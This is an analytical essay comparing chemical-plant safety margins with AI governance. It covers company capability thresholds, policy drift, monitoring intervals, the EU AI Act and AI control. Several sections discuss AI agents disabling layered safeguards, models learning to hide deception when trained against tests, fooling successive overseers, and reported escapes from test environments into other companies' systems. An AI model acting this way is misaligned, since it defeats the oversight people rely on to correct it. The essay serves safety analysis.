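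METR and Anthropic measure doubling differently. METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018–2024. Progress on well-specified tasks also may not represent progress overall. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR, as people living near a chemical plant have to trust the inspector.

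OpenAI's comparable threshold is higher. One of its two definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress would accumulate before this threshold is met. If "several months" means seven, that is 7 × 5 = 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other definition, a superhuman AI research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but it would be hard to agree on when one had arrived.

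The post also criticises OpenAI for certifying its own position on self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. This improves the feedback, but the assessors have less power than a regulator because they can publish but not veto.

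### Have the limits moved as models approached them?

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log that lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The main changes at the two companies include:

| Date | Change | Direction | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the interval between tests from three months to six | Outwards | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
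| April 2025 | OpenAI replaces its ban on releasing models above "medium" risk with a requirement for safeguards | Probably outwards | More capable models need reliable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must cover | Outwards | A "minor revision" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy around published safety goals and risk reports | Mixed | Keeps what worked, adds transparency and accountability |
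| August 2026 | OpenAI extends isolation and monitoring to more of its research and training | Inwards | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |

Anthropic made the first change after a small breach. It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, found that the delay improved them, and doubled the limit to six months. This closely resembles the storage tank case, in which the manager raised the maximum fill level after a few uneventful weeks above it. Anthropic had a good reason, because a poor test can miss a dangerous ability, but that reason would also have supported a smaller extension, such as to three and a half months.

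Anthropic introduced the insider exemption eight days before the original limit would have applied, with the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Guarding against a skilled employee who means to steal a model is very difficult, and a company may sensibly decline to promise protection it cannot deliver.

OpenAI's change is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) describes the earlier policy as a refusal to release anything above medium risk, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them. A model rated High under the new levels might therefore have passed under both versions if its safeguards were excellent. OpenAI replaced a stated level for the remaining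 risk with the vaguer standard "sufficiently minimize".

Fortune also reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If every developer had such a clause, the least cautious would set the limit for all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shared limits would remove the pressure to match less cautious rivals, if developers could agree on them and check one another's compliance.

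Anthropic rewrote its policy when the old method was becoming hard to apply. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) introduced the new policy. In April it added that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. That month it also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, call for outside review of its risk reports.

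Some readers had thought that "doubling" in the research threshold might refer to researchers' productivity. In another April edit, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress in AI abilities. Anthropic considered this a clarification, which is fair. The threshold is probably reached later under this reading, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power.

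The pattern fits Cook and Rasmussen's prediction that limits move outwards gradually in quiet periods and inwards suddenly after a publicised incident. But five changes at two companies are too few to confirm it, and the companies were also learning how to test models, which would have led them to revise their limits anyway. The timing of two of the outward changes is a better sign of drift, because each came just after a company had missed a limit or just before it would have had to meet one.

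### How much margin does a threshold need?

A developer that tests its models at intervals cannot see what happens in between. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, over an interval of *t* months, ability grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

which is 1.8 for a quarterly review and 3.2 for a half-yearly one. To be sure of acting before a model crosses a threshold, a developer that reviews twice a year must therefore act when a model reaches about a third of it. The developer also needs time to build safeguards, which adds to the exponent just as a driver's reaction time adds to the stopping distance:

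| Time needed to build safeguards | Quarterly review | Half-yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 5.7 |

OpenAI released Astra about a month after its first warning. With reviews every six months and a month to prepare, the alarm would have to be set at about a quarter of the threshold.

The calculation also shows how a margin can shrink without anybody deciding to reduce it. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, ability grew by a factor of 1.35 between quarterly reviews. With reviews six months apart and the doubling time down to 3.6 months, the factor rises to 3.2. A policy log records the longer review interval but not the shorter doubling time.

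The forum post on OpenAI's threshold suggests a measurable alternative: halt when AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours. Two working months are about 333 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from 27, so on the current trend a model would reach that limit in about 13 months. A developer that holds reviews every six months and needs a month to prepare would have to start preparing when models reach around 87 hours, about six months from now.

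These figures assume that something measurable grows smoothly, but abilities arrive in steps, with each new model. It helps that companies test most new models before release as well as at fixed intervals. Still, OpenAI had already trained Astra when a few days of tests first led it to suspect that the model was Critical. Danger also may not be proportional to the length of a task. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer of this sort, but the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It added that current methods could not predict such buffers with confidence.

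### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with a goal. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice define their own levels of risk and explain which they would accept, which is closer to a safety case than to a prescriptive rule.

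Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that first took 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later, far below the limit. More capable models would then fall below the limit even though its wording had not changed. The Commission can amend the number, but it has to notice the change in time.

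Companies may also work with two sets of limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for the AI Act, uses the legal thresholds for computing power. The company's *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. That gap of more than five years is a little short of Rasmussen's six to ten years. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

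The first major cases under the Act may concern test environments that AI agents escaped from. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Act applies only once a model reaches the market, but the agents broke into other companies' systems before then. OpenAI's own rules for Critical models apply from development onwards, but only OpenAI can enforce them.

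## Where does the comparison between a plant and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Engineers can keep a chemical reactor within limits because they can find out where the limits are, the reactor does not try to get past them, it runs in conditions its designers knew about, and its automatic trip acts faster than the pressure can rise. Each of these may be untrue of an AI system. Kroll and colleagues still argue that AI systems "are not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that developers who treat AI as an alien technology ignore what other industries learned from their disasters.

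### Can people find the boundary before crossing it?

Engineers can calculate that a vessel will burst at about 35 bar, and they can burst a similar one to check. AI developers have no such calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit billions or trillions of numbers to data, so they have no blueprint from which to predict how the finished model will behave.

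Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other accidents were. For the chemical reactor, the guarantee came from a relief valve big enough for the worst expected fault, and the estimate was one accident in a million years. Current AI models are opaque, which makes firm guarantees difficult, and there is little accident history to base estimates on.

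A former ExxonMobil engineer makes a similar comparison in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligent AI. He writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of records and detailed causal models, while AI developers have benchmarks. Benchmarks also measure only the source of a danger. Knowing that a model can help design a pathogen is like knowing how much chlorine a tank holds. In both cases, the risk also depends on who might cause a release and how many people live nearby.

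Anthropic faced this problem when assessing the risk from biological weapons. By early 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Better access does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR described evidence with several plausible interpretations and said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

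Kroll's group argues that before Bhopal, *Challenger* and other catastrophes, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. The group would therefore say that ignorance of the boundary rarely causes disasters. One of their AI examples only partly fits this argument. An American healthcare model chose patients for extra care by using the past cost of their treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it. A HAZOP team might well have found it by asking "what could make spending lower than need?"

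This reply works for harms that resemble earlier ones. It is weaker for abilities no machine has had before, because there is no record of their effects. The difficulty also affects some boundaries more than others. For example, a company may not know at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, but it can say exactly which databases an agent's credentials give it access to.

The ExxonMobil engineer goes further, saying that mature industries don't start an operation until they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. He estimates that the largest risk companies routinely accept from a single source in a well-run refinery is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. His description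 of mature industries is generous, as the accidents at Texas City and Moerdijk show. The survey figure also reflects opinions about a whole field rather than a measured annual risk from one project. But his point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that figure, because an operator that cannot locate a boundary has a reason to stay further away from it.

### A refinery optimiser that obeys every limit

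It is difficult to maintain a safety margin when the software controlling a plant can raise output by operating closer to the plant's limits. In *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, Sutton imagines an AI controller for a crude unit, the part of a refinery that first separates crude oil by boiling it. The controller's task is to process as much oil as possible without exceeding limits such as the furnace temperature. It learns to raise output by 1 or 2 per cent by running very close to those limits. Sutton calls such a system "obedient but unsafe" because it breaks no rule, yet a drifting instrument or a sticking valve could now push the unit out of control.

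Suppose the furnace limit is 900 °C. Human operators keep the temperature around 880 because it wanders by about 5 degrees. The optimiser holds it much more steadily, so it can run at 897. If the temperature varies according to a normal distribution, the results are:

| | Operators | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 880 °C | 897 °C |
| Standard deviation | 5 °C | 1 °C |
| Time above the limit if the gauge is right | 0.003% | 0.1% |
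| Time above the limit if the gauge reads 5 °C low | 0.1% | 98% |

With an accurate gauge, the operators and the optimiser both keep the temperature within the limit almost all the time. A small gauge error barely changes this for the operators, but it puts the optimiser over the limit nearly all the time, even though every temperature it records is within the limit. The optimiser also leaves less time to respond to a fault. If a fault raises the temperature by 10 degrees a minute, it reaches 900 in two minutes when the operators are in control and in 18 seconds when the optimiser is.

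A real unit has many limits, and an optimiser may run it at several of them at once. If a unit has 20 limits and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being set too high, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Operators who stay well within all 20 may never discover the error. The optimiser could also exceed a limit that nobody wrote down, such as the maximum liquid level missing from BP's list at Texas City.

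Human operators also drift towards limits, as Rasmussen described, and Sutton notes that many existing control programs already tend to do the same. Software has an advantage if engineers write the limit as 880 instead of 900, because people under pressure may gradually use up the extra margin, while a correctly built controller will keep to 880 until somebody changes the number. Sutton's example therefore supports including measurement errors and recovery time in the written limit. This works only for limits that engineers know to write, and managers have to accept losing the 1 or 2 per cent.

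### What changes if the process can resist?

Sutton's optimiser does not try to deceive anyone. But Sourbut, whose control structure for AI appeared in the section on organisations, points out that AI can act on its overseers at any level, so safety is partly a security problem.

Layered safeguards protect much less well against an agent that can switch some of them off than against chance faults. If each of three safeguards is out of action for one hour in 100, independently of the others, all three are out together for one hour in a million, or about once in 114 years. An agent that can switch two of them off only has to wait for the third to fail, which takes about four days on average. Adding a fourth safeguard would help greatly against chance faults, but very little against an agent that could switch that one off too.

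Resistance also undermines testing. The former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Plants find hidden failures by testing equipment that normally does nothing. AI developers do something similar when they put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it does, the failure is evident. But if they then train the model to pass the test, it may learn to hide its deception rather than stop deceiving, and the failure becomes hidden. A relief valve doesn't create this problem because it can't recognise a test and behave differently.

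Safety engineers, however, have always had to deal with people who work around controls, as well as with passive equipment. Hospital staff hid empty beds, and pilots would have switched off a collision-avoidance system that annoyed them. Banks assume that some employees will steal, so they don't let one person both request a payment and approve it. Likewise, whatever enforces a limit on an AI agent has to be out of the agent's reach. For example, a cloud provider can keep backups that no command from the agent can delete. The comparison fails for an agent capable enough to break into the provider or persuade someone there to help. It is uncertain how soon that will matter, but AI agents have already escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

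### Byrnes on machines that invent

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early-stage design rather than this work himself, and does not call himself an expert in it. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026), he describes what his colleagues had to know:

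- what the device should do in every situation that matters;
- which temperatures, vibrations, loads and attacks it must withstand;
- how its performance follows from the properties of its parts.

The team then tested the device by taking many measurements and comparing each with the model's prediction, since a mismatch could reveal something the model had left out. They would have learned little from a test that only passes or fails. They could not test their solar probe component in the sun's atmosphere, but it worked there the first time.

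Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a very dumb mistake to reject other fields' safety practices and wanted hundreds of pages specifying what AI should do. The dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a cloud computing business, because such businesses did not exist. An AGI would do things nobody had thought of, which would make it both valuable and hard to specify.

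Byrnes sees a dilemma in setting an AGI's boundaries with only a list of things it must not do, such as breaking the law. If the AGI follows the letter of the list, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, one item saying "Don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys even that.

The dilemma is overstated. People disagree about what counts as bad, but a longer list with examples narrows the disagreement and gives courts, auditors and monitoring software something to check. Some prohibitions can also be enforced however the AGI interprets them. For example, a bank can refuse a payment. But Byrnes is right that writing the list leaves most of the work undone, because someone still has to make the AGI obey it in situations its writers didn't foresee.

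He separates reliability, which is success in familiar conditions, from robustness, which is success when conditions change. A car might succeed 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and fail completely in cold rain. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of safety evidence from one setting that did not hold in another. According to Kroll's group, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked on a military tanker aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed.

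Testing each AI model before building a slightly more capable one could help prevent disaster if developers knew what to measure. Some people expect this gradual approach to be enough, but Byrnes compares it to testing ever larger nuclear bombs to learn whether one might ignite the atmosphere, where every test would be reassuring until the last. The comparison holds if the tests record only whether disaster occurred. Physicists could instead measure and calculate how close a bomb would come to igniting the air.

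Byrnes still hopes that high-reliability engineering methods will eventually apply to AGI. An AGI able to entrench its own power would have to behave well the first time it got the chance, much as the probe had to work on arrival, and he considers these methods the bare minimum for ensuring that. They might work from a specification of the AGI's motives rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write one.

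Troynikov, a reader of his essay, suggested starting from what people know about an AGI. Nobody can predict its business plan, but it will need computers and electricity, which engineers can limit. They could also build a switch, disconnected from any network, that cuts the power to its data centre. Like a relief valve, the switch would work whatever caused the problem. It would not stop copies running elsewhere, and people would have to be willing to use it on a machine that might be earning them billions.

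An AI system's domain is therefore bounded if its owner chooses to bound it. The booking company's agent, for example, doesn't need to invent new industries. But Byrnes expects an enormous financial incentive to build AI that can invent them, so the bounds are most likely to disappear as Rasmussen's model describes, through economic pressure that moves an operation towards the edge of safety.

### Can overseers keep up?

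Sutton writes that loss of control becomes a dominant hazard once a system's speed or capacity for handling information exceeds people's ability to monitor it and intervene. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take an action every five seconds, for a total of 720,000 actions an hour. If a person needs two minutes to check each action, the company would need 24,000 reviewers working without a break to check them all.

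Checking a random 1 per cent of actions would still take 240 reviewers, and would miss 99 out of 100 harmful acts that consist of a single step. Monitoring software can check every action, but people would have to review what it flags. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 1,000, it would raise about 720 false alarms an hour and keep 24 people busy. Almost all the alarms they saw would be false, and they might come to treat them as the operators at Texas City treated their alarms.

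The variety of an AI's possible actions is a problem as well as their speed, but withholding a permission can block many different actions at once, much as the tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of disturbance in Ashby's example. If the AI has no permission to delete the backups, ten thousand different plans for deleting them will all end in an error message, and nobody has to understand any of the plans.

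Deployers can also slow an agent down, which plant operators can't do to a runaway reaction. A company might allow an agent ten deletions an hour and delay each one by a day. The company would lose some of the speed it was paying for, and a rival might not accept the same limits.

Another reader of Byrnes's essay proposed using many copies of an AI to check one another, as institutions do with fallible people. If three copies must agree and each independently misbehaves once in 1,000 decisions, all three misbehave together once in a billion. But copies of one model are not independent and may all make the same mistake, just as seven Waymo cars drove into the same lane closure on the same day. Models from different developers would make better checks, although they too may share training data and methods.

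Oversight of AI development faces a similar delay, because the evidence can be out of date when it arrives. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with dangerous biological work, and found that stronger models appear before such studies finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. People can therefore keep up with AI at a few well-chosen gates more easily than they can follow everything it does or keep their knowledge of its abilities current.

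### Gates throughout society

A writer using the name TeaSea has proposed on the forum LessWrong that people treat every part of society as a possible place for gates that constrain AI. TeaSea argues that the ways society already limits harm, such as laws and penalties, social conventions, financial incentives and physical barriers, were made for people. The prospect of prison, a fine or other people's disapproval may not deter an AI, so TeaSea wants a new layer of constraints suited to AI across all of society.

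TeaSea borrows the idea of an affordance, an action that an object makes possible. A person can sit on an office chair, spin in it or roll it across the floor, but can also drop it from a roof. People can prevent the drop with a hard constraint, such as bolting the chair down, or with a soft one, such as the shared belief that dropping chairs on people is wrong. An AI has to sense the world, act on it and pass signals between sensing and acting, and people could constrain it at each of these points.

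One reader thought the idea could be important but complained that the post amounted to "Someone will have to do something" and became concrete only when it discussed the chair. TeaSea accepted the criticism and planned a follow-up with examples of controls. Another reader observed that capable AI agents might build their own supply chains and organisations, and that constraints on human society would not apply to these.

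The first criticism is fair, but there are concrete cases. A laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences whether the customer is a person or a machine. A bank can require a customer to confirm a large transfer in person. Both controls work even if the customer doesn't fear prison. Punishment can also still work to some extent, because a fine can deter the company that deploys an AI even if it doesn't deter the AI. This no longer works if the AI escapes the company's control.

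TeaSea concedes that redesigning every object and institution would be impractical, so its proposal needs a way to choose which ones to redesign. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that people who manage AI risk lack a framework for comparing places to intervene, such as data, models, applications and policies. One sensible test is whether a dangerous plan has to pass through a given point. Money, computing power and specialised materials meet that test much better than ordinary objects such as office chairs.

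### Steinhardt's doubts about ordinary engineering

In *Complex systems are hard to control*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a reason to expect that such constraints will not work as intended. He argues that neural networks, like the societies that use them, are complex adaptive systems, and that attempts to control such systems often have unintended effects. For example, a city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may attract so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became more careful as cases rose and less careful as cases fell, which made many policies surprisingly ineffective.

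Engineers normally rely on reliable parts, separate modules and redundancy. Steinhardt thinks all three are less useful for AI. Modules adapt to one another, as the branches of the American government have done despite the separation of powers. Redundancy can make a system harder to change. For example, neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so altering one copy may have little effect.

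A commenter objected that his examples were mostly single attempts at control, and that people who keep trying can learn from the results. Fusion research supports this. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is so unstable that nobody can predict its movements for long, and without control it would soon touch the walls. Fast sensors and magnets can hold it in place by detecting small movements and correcting them before they grow. Quick feedback can therefore make up for poor prediction if the controller can measure the right thing and act strongly enough. A city planning a highway has no comparable way to measure the effects quickly or correct them.

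Steinhardt concludes that traditional engineering is insufficient, not that control is impossible. Several of his remedies are constraints, such as training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point and leaving some systems unbuilt. He also warns against starting with weak oversight and improving it gradually, because a model could learn to fool each overseer in turn, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic when the dose is too low. With good oversight from the start, the model would never be rewarded for small deceptions.

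### Can boundaries replace good goals?

Some of those remedies restrict what an AI can do. Others, which researchers call alignment, give it goals that fit what people want. Alignment might seem unnecessary if boundaries were good enough. An aircraft's safety filter, for example, keeps the aircraft away from the ground whatever the pilot intends.

This is roughly true of an agent with a narrow job and few permissions. It becomes less true as the agent can do more, because permitted actions can combine into harmful plans. Suppose three agents work within the same limits, each carrying out 1,000 plans a day, and one in 10,000 of the plans those limits allow would cause serious harm. An agent that chooses plans without regard to harm will carry out a harmful one about once every ten days. One that recognises and avoids 99 per cent of harmful plans will do so about once every 1,000 days. One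 that is trying to cause harm can search for such a plan and may find one within hours.

Good goals can't replace boundaries. The operators at Moerdijk meant no harm, but they turned up the heat on their reactor because they were wrong about the catalyst. A well-meaning AI with the same false belief would have done the same. Developers also can't yet verify a model's goals well enough to rely on them alone.

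In Leveson's terms, an agent is a controller, and a controller needs a goal, so alignment could count as one more constraint, which the developer places inside the agent. But an analyst should not multiply the failure rate of alignment by the failure rates of the other safeguards, because these failures are not independent. When alignment fails in a capable agent, every other safeguard has to withstand an agent that is looking for ways around it, which does not happen in a plant when a valve sticks.

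Safety depends more on an AI's goals when people set fewer limits on its work. If the booking company's agent had poor goals, strict permissions and separate backups could still protect most of the data. Byrnes's machine would spend years inventing businesses that nobody had imagined, so people could set far fewer boundaries in advance, and much more would depend on what it was trying to do.
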